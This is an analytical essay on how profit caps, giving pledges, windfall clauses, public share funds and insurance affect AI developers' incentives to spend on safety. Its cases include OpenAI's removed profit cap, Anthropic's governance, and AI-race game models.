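Some financial claims have survived radical change. Yale University owns a bond that a Dutch water board issued in 1648, and collected interest on it in 2015, even though French and German armies had both occupied the Netherlands since it was issued. Also in 2015, Britain paid off the last of its perpetual bonds, some of which had refinanced debts dating back to the South Sea Bubble, a financial crash of 1720. Britain's creditors had kept receiving interest through two world wars and the Industrial Revolution, the closest precedent for an economic transformation by AI.

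We remember these bonds because they survived, but governments have canceled others. In 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government canceled the tsars' debts, and foreign lenders lost their money. Stable democracies sometimes reduce claims too. In 1933 the US Congress canceled contract terms that entitled creditors to payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation for private contracts by five votes to four. Creditors still received their dollars, but the government had cut the dollar's gold value by 41%.

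If a future government reduced the value of AI shares by the same proportion, the owners in the running example would keep $472 billion. Their motive to spend on safety would be seriously weakened but far from eliminated. They would spend about $1.6 billion instead of $2.1 billion, and the remaining risk would rise from 0.125% to 0.21%.

The historical record is more encouraging for owners than for victims. The Dutch bond still pays because the water board survived each war and someone was always there to present the bond. Victims of a catastrophe may lack the working courts and money for lawyers that owners who do well out of AI will probably have.

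## What did OpenAI's profit cap do to incentives, and why was it removed?

OpenAI had a profit cap from March 2019 to October 2025. The cap would have mattered most after AI had made investors extremely rich, but OpenAI dropped it before making a profit. It is still the best real example of a limit on an AI developer's gains.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they created a company, OpenAI LP, that could raise money from investors. OpenAI (2019) described the arrangement:

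1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that its mission came before their returns.
2. Each investor negotiated a cap in advance. Employees' returns had a cap too.
3. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected later investors to get lower multiples as the company made progress.
4. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

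Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained at the time.

OpenAI did not publish the caps it set after the first investment round, which did not include Microsoft (Fortune, 2019). *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) cites a press rumor that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was capped at 20 times. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now," apparently for new investors. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compounded, a cap of 100 times would rise to about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. Investors who had reached a rising cap could earn more by waiting, because a $20 billion limit would become $24 billion a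 year later.

The table shows who would receive what in a hypothetical company. The first investors put in $100 million with a 100-fold cap and own 10%. Later investors put in $10 billion with a 20-fold cap and own 80%. The nonprofit owns the other 10% and receives everything above the caps. The last column shows what the nonprofit would have if it owned an ordinary 26% stake instead, the share OpenAI's nonprofit received in 2025.

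| Company's value | First investors | Later investors | Nonprofit | Nonprofit with an ordinary 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion | $10 billion | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | $10 billion | $200 billion | $40 billion | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $200 billion | $290 billion | $130 billion |
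| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $200 billion | $790 billion | $260 billion |

The first investors reach their cap when the company is worth $100 billion, and the later ones reach theirs at $250 billion. Every dollar beyond that goes to the nonprofit.

A real investor with a 100-fold cap reaches it when the company's value has grown 100-fold since they bought in, provided their percentage stake hasn't changed. Someone who bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $3 billion would reach the cap at $300 billion, or at $600 billion if later share sales had halved their percentage stake. OpenAI's valuation reached $300 billion in early 2025. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson wrote that this might put some of the earliest investors close to their limit.

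### What the cap did to investors' incentives

Suppose the invented company is worth $250 billion and its managers propose a gamble with an even chance of making it worth $400 billion or $50 billion. The average is $225 billion, so the gamble is bad for the company as a whole. The capped investors would refuse it because they would share in the loss but not in the gain, and their combined claim would fall from $210 billion to an average of $127.5 billion.

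The nonprofit's average payout, however, would rise from $40 billion to $97.5 billion. With no caps, all the owners would hold fixed percentages of the company, and none of them would want the gamble. The cap therefore removes investors' incentive to seek extreme outcomes and gives that incentive to whoever receives the profits above the cap. The nonprofit is like the shareholders of an indebted company, whose stake works as an option, and the capped investors are like the lenders.

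The caps' effect on safety spending depends on how successful the company already is. Suppose the invented company is still young, with a 10% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and a 90% chance of becoming worth $50 billion. A catastrophe that destroyed it would cost the investors $131 billion on average without caps and $62 billion with them. The investors would still bear most of the cost of safety, because the company would probably never reach the caps. The caps therefore weaken their reason to pay for precautions at this stage.

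Once the company is worth $1 trillion, safety costs the investors nothing. If the company spends another $1 billion on precautions, the nonprofit's claim drops from $790 billion to $789 billion and the investors still have their $210 billion. The investors would want the company to keep spending for as long as it lowered the risk at all. In the running example, where the risk starts at 1% and each halving costs $690 million, a nonprofit that counted only its own money would spend $2.1 billion, while a single owner of the whole company would spend $2.3 billion. The cap therefore makes little difference to safety if the nonprofit, which receives everything above the cap, is in charge.

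Weiss gives an example in which a cap leads an investor to oppose a safety feature. Two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and either can veto the feature. It has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, by costing too much. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and approves it. An owner who can receive at most $50 million objects, because they gain nothing from the good result and lose $5 million in the bad one. A cap of $5 million would make the owner indifferent, and a cap of $500 million would not affect the decision.

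The result depends on treating the feature as a financial gamble. If the feature instead cost a certain $1 million and removed a 2% chance that the company would be destroyed, the owner with the $50 million cap would gain half a million dollars on average and approve it. Weiss's warning therefore applies more to safety measures with uncertain commercial returns than to those that prevent a collapse.

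### Whose payoff guided OpenAI's decisions?

Under the cap, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI also had the most to gain financially from a gamble, but its directors could not keep the returns above the cap for themselves. Only a minority of them could hold a stake in the company, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. Directors who took the mission seriously would also have counted harm to outsiders. In the running example, that would have raised the amount at stake from $800 billion to $5.8 trillion.

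Investors' incentives still mattered because investors could put pressure on the board, which had full legal control but needed other people's money and work. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to quit, Microsoft announced that it would hire him, and investors considered writing down their holdings to zero. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

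Even well-meaning directors may give in to such pressure. In another of Weiss's examples, a product would be worth 15 to society with a safety feature and 5 without it. An investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately. A public-spirited board will accept the 5, because otherwise the company would close and achieve nothing.

A cap should make investors less inclined to use that power, because they gain less from extra profit. But this applies only to investors who want profit from their shares. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups between January and mid-October 2023. He also cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals such as early access to technology. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own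 products and sell computing to OpenAI, and the cap did not limit either benefit. In October 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That is almost twice what Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was then worth, although Microsoft has to pay for the data centers.

### Capped bonuses in European banks

Since 2014, European Union law has limited the bonuses of senior bankers and others who take significant risks for their banks. A bonus may not exceed the person's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders approve. Lawmakers hoped that bankers with less to gain from a big win would take less risk.

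Under the rule, average variable pay for bankers who earned at least €1 million fell from 317% of fixed pay in 2013 to 127% in 2014, according to the European Banking Authority. Part of that drop came from higher salaries. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) compared executives and banks that the cap affected strongly with those it affected less, before and after the change. It found that banks raised fixed pay to make up for the lost bonuses, and that more executives left, mainly chief executives of banks that were doing badly. It found no reduction in the banks' risk, although it describes this evidence as only suggestive.

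The study provides limited evidence about what happens when people lose the chance of a large reward, because the banks largely compensated them. A laboratory experiment that Harris, Mercieca and colleagues published through the Bank of England in 2018 provides more direct evidence. Participants chose between investments, and those with a capped bonus took less risk than those whose bonus grew in proportion to their results. However, the difference shrank or disappeared when participants had to reach a performance target to earn any bonus. There was also some evidence that people with a cap put less effort into finding good projects.

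A cap may also affect when people report success. Healy (1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, found that managers who had reached their maximum bonus tended to choose accounting methods that moved profit into later years.

Britain abolished its version of the banking cap in October 2023. Its regulators argued that the cap had pushed up salaries, which banks cannot easily cut in a bad year. OpenAI's cap was harder to get around in that way because it limited total returns rather than the ratio of bonuses to salary. Investors could raise their own limit only by putting in more money or negotiating a higher multiple. The banking evidence suggests that a cap can reduce the appetite for risk if it really limits rewards, but that the people it affects will look for other ways to be paid, some of which Microsoft already had.

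### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

By 2024 OpenAI needed far more money than its founders had imagined, and investors were attaching conditions. Weiss quotes a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion, with the option to reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* gives $26.6 billion as the amount investors could reportedly claw back.

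In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, Nobel laureates and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the profit cap. In a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that demand for AI tools had turned out to be much greater than expected and that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

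Obsolete doubted the argument about many companies. If competition meant that OpenAI would never make trillions, the caps would never take effect and nobody would need to remove them. Investors' eagerness to remove the caps suggested that they still expected enormous profits.

That objection is only partly right, because some caps would take effect long before OpenAI dominated the world. The investor who bought in at a $3 billion valuation would reach a 100-fold cap at $300 billion, and one who bought in at $300 billion would reach a five-fold cap at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is already worth more than that, and it has strong competitors. So investors could reasonably dislike the caps even if they didn't expect OpenAI to dominate the world.

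Competition is also a better argument for removing the cap than the one Altman gave. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of returning 50 times an investor's money and otherwise return nothing. The average return is five times the investment. If one of them caps returns at 20 times, its average falls to two. Selling its shares at a lower price would not help, because the cap is a multiple of what the investor pays. To match its rival, it would have to raise the cap to 50 times, where the cap would have no effect. When OpenAI adopted its cap, it had few rivals for this kind of money. By 2025, investors could buy into Anthropic or xAI without a cap. A developer that caps returns when its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, as is one that delays a model when its rivals don't.

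Olson feared that without a cap, OpenAI would release systems faster and with less caution. The earlier race example suggests this would happen only if lifting the cap raised investors' gain from winning the race by a larger percentage than it raised the value of their existing business.

### What the nonprofit got in exchange

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The company became a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic also uses. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion (board chair Bret Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion.

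The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so it now shares in small successes as well as huge ones. Not For Private Gain, the group that had organized the appeal to the attorneys general, compares this stake with the nonprofit's earlier share, reportedly about 2% plus everything above the caps, in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group could not judge whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps.

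Whether the nonprofit is better off with its old claim or an ordinary 26% stake depends on the company's value, V, and on K, the most that all the capped owners could receive together. Once all the caps bind, the old claim is worth V − K and the stake is worth 0.26V. The two are equal when V is 1.35 times K. Above that point, the old claim is worth more, and the difference grows by 74 cents for every extra dollar of company value. In the table, K is $210 billion, so the break-even value is $284 billion. If OpenAI's caps had added up to $1 trillion, the break-even value would be $1.35 trillion, a little above OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion.

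The exchange also removed most of the nonprofit's financial incentive to gamble. In the hypothetical example, the gamble would have gained the nonprofit $57.5 billion on average under the caps, but would lose it $6.5 billion on average if it held an ordinary 26% stake in the company.

The Foundation's warrant, its right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold, brings some of that reason back. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time of the change, so even if it issued no new shares, it would have to be worth about $5 trillion to trigger the warrant. The warrant rewards reaching a high target, and rewards of that kind weakened the effect of the cap in the Bank of England experiment.

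Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favor speed. This concern assumes that the tenfold rise must happen within 15 years, but OpenAI's description refers to the price after 15 years. If the later price is what counts, the Foundation would gain nothing from a price that shot up in 2030 and had collapsed by 2040, so it would have less reason to hurry and more reason to avoid a disaster. It would still have a reason to prefer a very large success to a moderately large one.

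OpenAI's executives presented the change mainly as a way to pay for computing. According to the *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*, Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the change removed the biggest obstacle to advancing AI. Achiam said the Foundation could start useful work much sooner. That is an advantage over the cap, which would have paid the nonprofit only after investors had received their full returns. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against AI risks.

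At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an early investor who bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would have about 208 times the original investment, assuming later share sales halved the investor's stake. Under the 2019 terms, everything above 100 times would have gone to the nonprofit. Two annual increases of 20% would have raised that limit to 144 times.

### Control without a cap

OpenAI now relies on rules about who makes decisions. The attorneys general required the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. In November 2025, though, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. Based on shareholdings just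 after the change, the other owners could reach two-thirds without the Foundation if about 90% of their votes agreed.

Anthropic has never had a profit cap. It relies instead on a trust and on a special share held by the founders. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its board, while the founders' share decides most other votes. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share follows the public shareholders' vote. The trust's share has no end date.

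Weiss doubts that outsiders such as the trustees will always make safer decisions than founders who want to make money. Independent people have less reason to take risks for profit, but they may not understand the technology well enough to recognize a danger, and founders will nearly always know more about it. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security institute, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are well qualified to judge what a technology could do to society, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to assess a technical danger inside a model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

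Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the December 3 price, 80% of those shares would be worth $164 billion.

Unlike a cap, the pledge still leaves a founder better off with an enormous success than with a large one, because a founder who gives away 80% keeps 20 cents of every dollar that the original shares gain. The pledge reduces the founder's loss in a catastrophe and the founder's share of safety spending by the same proportion. For a catastrophe the founder would survive, these two effects cancel out.

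The pledge makes the founder more careful about a catastrophe that would kill everyone. In the earlier example, the founder had $16 billion of shares in a $1.6 trillion company and a life worth $18 billion, and wanted the company to spend as if it had $3.4 trillion at stake. After giving away 80% of the shares, the founder would have $3.2 billion of shares and the same life to lose, but would bear only a fifth of a cent of each dollar spent on safety. The founder would then want the company to spend as if it had $10.6 trillion at stake, which would cut the remaining risk by about two-thirds. This assumes the founder doesn't value what charities would do with the money. A founder who valued it as much as personal wealth would have the same incentives as before the pledge.

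Founders can give away most of their money and still help decide how to vote the special share, as long as each keeps at least 2% of the shares they had when the company went public. But they can also withdraw their pledges to give, which Anthropic's filing describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a subsidiary that will give money away. Its board may, but need not, add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the $83 at which it first sold shares to the public. The first such step would come at $124.50, about 3% above the December 3 price. Investors whose shares had gained 50% would still be up 47% after giving up 2% to the fund, so the arrangement hardly changes their incentives.

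## Would a promise to share extreme profits make developers safer?

A windfall clause gives away only part of a company's profits, and only once they are larger than almost any company has ever earned, whereas OpenAI's cap gave away everything above a fixed return. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth. The argument that it would also make developers safer came a year later, from a model of an AI race.

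### What a company would owe

A company that signs the clause promises to give away a share of its annual profits before income tax, and that share rises as its profits grow. O'Keefe and colleagues set the profit thresholds as percentages of world output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
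|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits reach 2% of world output. It would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9%, and a fifth of the last 1%. That comes to 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. At 20% of world output, it would owe about a third.

When they wrote, only the oil producer Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the third. Anthropic is still in the first bracket. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, which would be about 0.06% of world output even if it were all profit.

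In 2020, the promise looked cheap. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, lets directors give away company money if the gift is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it is signed. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015.

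The same promise would cost far more now. If those payments were ten years away and had a 10% chance of falling due, the same method would put the cost of signing at about $170 billion, or roughly a tenth of what Anthropic is worth. A board would find that much harder to defend as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and his co-authors had warned that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign.

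They want the clause mostly because of how AI could distribute wealth. AI might put many people out of work and make a few shareholders extremely rich, and the shared profits could soften both effects. O'Keefe explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that the name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

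They also suggest that the clause would make companies bear some of the harm their inventions cause. That is doubtful, because companies pay only if they make extreme profits, and a company that destroys itself in a catastrophe makes none. If the $800 billion developer in the running example were certain to give away a tenth of its gains, its owners would have less to protect. They would spend $2.0 billion on safety instead of $2.1 billion, and the remaining risk would rise from 0.125% to 0.14%. Any gain in safety has to come from the clause's effect on competition.

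### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

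A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing: a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to it. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it would as soon have a disaster as lose. (This e has nothing to do with the constant in the formula for safety spending.)

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. If Δ is the gap in capability between the top two, the winner's safety is

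Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing (half of 0.4). If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing, so it would overtake.

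With n teams, and μ at least as large as e, the average risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

For two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, this gives 22.9%. With five teams it is 45%.

The result depends on what the teams know. In the same two-team race, the risk is about 19% if each team knows only its own capability. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. A clause can therefore reduce the risk in this model only when developers have some idea of how strong they are. Real developers do, since they test their own models constantly and can try their rivals' models as soon as they are released.

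### How sharing the prize slows the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a clause to this race under which the winner gives away a fraction t of the prize, called the pledged share. Donation enmity, d, measures how little the firms care about the causes that receive the money. A firm values a donated dollar at 1 − d times a dollar it keeps. If d is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the firm.

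Suppose both firms pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.4. A safe win used to be worth 1. Now it is worth 0.8, of which 0.5 is money the winner keeps and 0.3 is the good it sees in the donation. Losing to a safe rival used to be worth 0.5 and is now worth 0.55, because the loser values the donation too. Losing used to cost a firm half the value of winning, and now it costs 31%. That percentage takes the place of enmity in the formulas above. In general it equals

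e(1 − t)/(1 − td)

The table shows how this works in the two-firm race under different pledges. Average payoffs are scaled so that a certain, safe win with no clause is worth 1 to a firm.

| Pledged share | Enmity after the pledge | Average risk of disaster | Each firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| A quarter | 0.42 | 19.4% | 0.574 |
| Half | 0.31 | 14.8% | 0.575 |
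| Three quarters | 0.18 | 8.7% | 0.582 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

A small pledge leaves the firms slightly worse off than no pledge, because they give up more in profit than they gain in safety, but a full pledge removes the danger and leaves them better off.

All of the improvement comes from the value that losing firms place on the donations, and shrinking the prize has no effect by itself. If the firms placed no value on the donations, a pledge of half would cut the value of winning from 1 to 0.5 and the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.25. Losing would still be worth half as much as winning, so the risk would stay at 22.9%. The developer with no existing business in the earlier race example behaved the same way.

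That is a lot to ask of a company, because its leaders may care about medical research or poverty almost as much as about their own money, but most outside shareholders probably don't. Tan's proposal to pay the losing developer directly avoids this problem, because the loser surely values money it receives itself.

The illustrative rates are also too low to make much difference. A winner whose profits reached 2% of world output would give away a tenth of them, which would lower the risk in this race only from 22.9% to 21.5%. If profits reached 20% of world output, the risk would be 17.9%. A clause meant to slow a race would need to take most of the winner's profits.

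### Would developers sign, and would they stay?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed. This condition matters because each firm would prefer that the other sign alone. By the same reasoning, if only one of the two firms in a race pledges half the prize, the average risk still falls, to 19.2%, but the signer's average payoff drops from 0.578 to 0.523 while its rival's rises to 0.630.

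Making the clause conditional on every firm signing removes the temptation to benefit from the others' pledges without making one, because a single refusal cancels the clause for everyone. Two firms would then accept a full pledge if they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more, and five firms would accept at 33 cents or more. The threshold is lower for five firms because the risk of disaster when they race without a clause is so high that each has little to lose by giving up the prize.

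But one holdout can then block the agreement, and more competitors mean more potential holdouts. American developers compete with Chinese ones, so a purely American clause would not meet the condition. O'Keefe and colleagues looked briefly at Chinese company law and found that it encourages corporate giving, so the law may not be the main obstacle. Getting rival companies in rival countries to trust each other's promises would be harder. The condition also leaves open what happens when a new competitor appears after everyone else has signed.

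Firms that sign could also later want to leave. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that they rarely would once they learned who was ahead, but the two-firm race suggests that the leader usually would. Under a full pledge, the leader receives 0.6. Without a clause, it receives a payoff equal to its own safety level, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead in capability is more than 0.3, and that happens 72% of the time.

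In this model, weak enforcement would hurt the people promised the money much more than it would hurt safety. If leaders could withdraw whenever it suited them, they would usually never pay. But safety would fall only slightly, because leaders would withdraw only when they were far enough ahead to be fairly careful anyway. The average risk would be 3.3%, compared with 22.9% without a clause.

### When safety costs money

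In this race, the only drawback of safety is lost speed. If safety also costs money, the pledge reduces spending on it, because the owners have less to protect. Suppose the developer with an $800 billion stake pledges half its gains and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Its stake falls to $640 billion, it spends $1.9 billion on safety instead of $2.1 billion, and the remaining risk rises from 0.125% to 0.156%. If it saw no value in the donations, the risk would double to 0.25%.

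So the same pledge can lengthen a developer's delays and shrink its safety budget. The two effects come from different models, so we can't simply add them up. But both improve when the developer cares more about the recipients, which is a good reason to choose causes that developers think are worthwhile.

The clause's definition of profit helps a little, because safety spending is subtracted from the profit a company has to share. A company in the 20% bracket gives away 20 cents less for each extra dollar it spends on safety. If its profits are 2% of world output, it gives away about a tenth of them but saves a fifth of each extra dollar spent on safety, so it has slightly more reason to spend than it would without the clause. But much of the work that makes a system safe has to happen before the system earns a windfall, when the company owes nothing under the clause and pays the full cost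 of safety. A better clause would let companies deduct their earlier safety spending from what they owe later.

### Investors and innovation

Investors might prefer companies that haven't signed such a promise, and the more public-spirited developers would then fall behind. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the recipients in shares instead of cash and giving new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

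Protecting new investors in this way would create a loophole. Suppose the founders hold 100 shares that are subject to the clause and the company then sells 300 that are exempt. The clause now covers only a quarter of the profits, so a 20% rate takes 5% of the total. A developer could therefore shrink the share of profits it owes by raising more money, and leading developers already raise enormous amounts.

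The problem is smaller than it was for OpenAI's cap, though. A clause that takes a tenth of the profits makes each share worth about a tenth less, so the company can attract investors by cutting its share price by about the same proportion. Cutting the price doesn't work with a cap set as a multiple of what the investor pays. The cost of a clause falls mainly on the people who own the company when it signs.

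A clause might also discourage innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause affects only very unlikely levels of profit, that companies keep at least half of every extra dollar, and that less innovation may be acceptable when the public bears much of the danger. The first argument was stronger in 2020 than it is today.

The timing of costs matters too. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on a new model before it owes anything, and the model later brings in $120 billion while the company is in the 20% bracket. The developer keeps $96 billion, so it loses $4 billion on a project that would otherwise have made $20 billion. The clause would discourage both ordinary research and a last, expensive push toward a dangerous system. Losing the research would be a waste, but discouraging the push might be welcome, since owners who can leave harm to outsiders start too many risky projects.

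### Who controls the donations?

The most damaging objection is that the promise could give a chief executive control over a large share of the profits. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that a company's profits normally go to a wide range of shareholders, including pension funds. Under a loosely written clause, the chief executive might direct half of them. A founding chief executive who owns 10% of the company would then receive 5% of the profits instead of 10%, but would control another 50%. That money couldn't be spent on personal luxuries, but it could buy a great deal of influence, and many technology executives have strong and conflicting political views.

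Suppose that in the two-firm race model, the winner gives half the prize to causes it chooses and values that money as much as what it keeps. The loser dislikes those causes and values each donated dollar at 20 cents. A safe win is still worth 1, but losing to a safe rival is worth 0.35 instead of 0.5. The average risk of disaster rises from 22.9% without this kind of profit-sharing clause to 29.0% with it.

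Commenters on the essay reply that the original proposal would send the money to a trust outside the company's control. The essay's author answers that managers would probably have a lot of say in how the company set up the trust. Board oversight would prevent gross abuses, but many technology companies have boards full of the founder's friends.

The essay's own remedy is to name the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. Its options include equal cash payments to everyone in the world, payments to all Americans, and even leaving the money untouched in a bank account. Paying the investors of all the competing developers might reduce the incentive to race, but would probably break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Tan's plan to pay the loser could have the same problem. Equal cash payments look like the best option because no executive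 controls them and hardly anyone would strongly object.

### What developers have offered instead

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest equivalent until the company removed it in 2025. Since then, companies and politicians have turned to giving shares to the public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026) that developers, before their stock market listings, began to describe such sharing as necessary to deal with the job disruption AI could cause.

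Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the closest current arrangement to a windfall clause, because its stake can grow each time the company's value rises by a 50% step. After a tenfold rise, the fund could hold 15% of the shares if each step is measured from the last, or 41% if every step equals half the original baseline. Unlike a windfall clause, though, the fund lets the board decide at each step whether to add anything.

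The objection about control also applies to the fund, because Anthropic owns it. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the money might go to charities as large donations or directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, the uses a rival would probably resent most. It has not named the recipients.

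OpenAI has discussed a different plan with the White House. It has reportedly offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a fund that would pay returns to citizens, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At OpenAI's latest valuation, 5% would be worth about $63 billion. Elon Musk has promised every child in America one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

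Politicians have asked for more. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a national fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The bill has not become law. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the fund would hold $7 trillion of shares and criticizes the idea, arguing that technology companies are very different from the oil industries behind funds like Norway's. In Britain, the member of Parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne, *A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

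The voluntary gifts are too small to change a race much. If both firms in the model pledged 5% of the prize, the average risk would fall from 22.9% to 22.3%. A compulsory transfer of half the shares would be the same size as the pledge that cut the risk to 14.8%, and it wouldn't need the companies' consent. But it wouldn't cover developers outside the United States, and it would reduce the risk only if the people running the companies valued what the fund did with the money.

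Giving the public shares has two advantages over promising it future profits. The public receives the shares now, while courts can still enforce the transfer. And as a shareholder, the public bears part of the cost of safety and receives part of the gains, so the other owners have as much reason to spend on safety as before. A windfall clause has that effect only once the windfall has arrived.

A fund that owned half of every leading developer would also gain nothing when one of them beat another. Unlike an ordinary owner of a single developer, it would therefore have a financial reason to oppose a race, and it could act on that reason if it could vote its shares.

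A government that partly owned AI companies might become reluctant to regulate them. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that developers may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. If the US government owned half of Anthropic, a safety rule that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the fund about $8 billion. Governments also answer to the people a catastrophe would hurt, so they should still be willing to accept that loss, but it would be immediately visible, unlike the disaster the rule prevented.

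## Can insurance restore the missing incentive?

Insurance changes what owners lose but not what they gain. If the law makes a company insure the damage it couldn't pay for itself, the company pays a premium for that risk every year, and the premium falls if the company becomes safer. Many countries already require drivers and nuclear power plants to be insured. This remedy works best for small companies, because the leading AI developers are worth so much that no policy on sale would add much to what their owners already stand to lose.

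### How a premium replaces a loss

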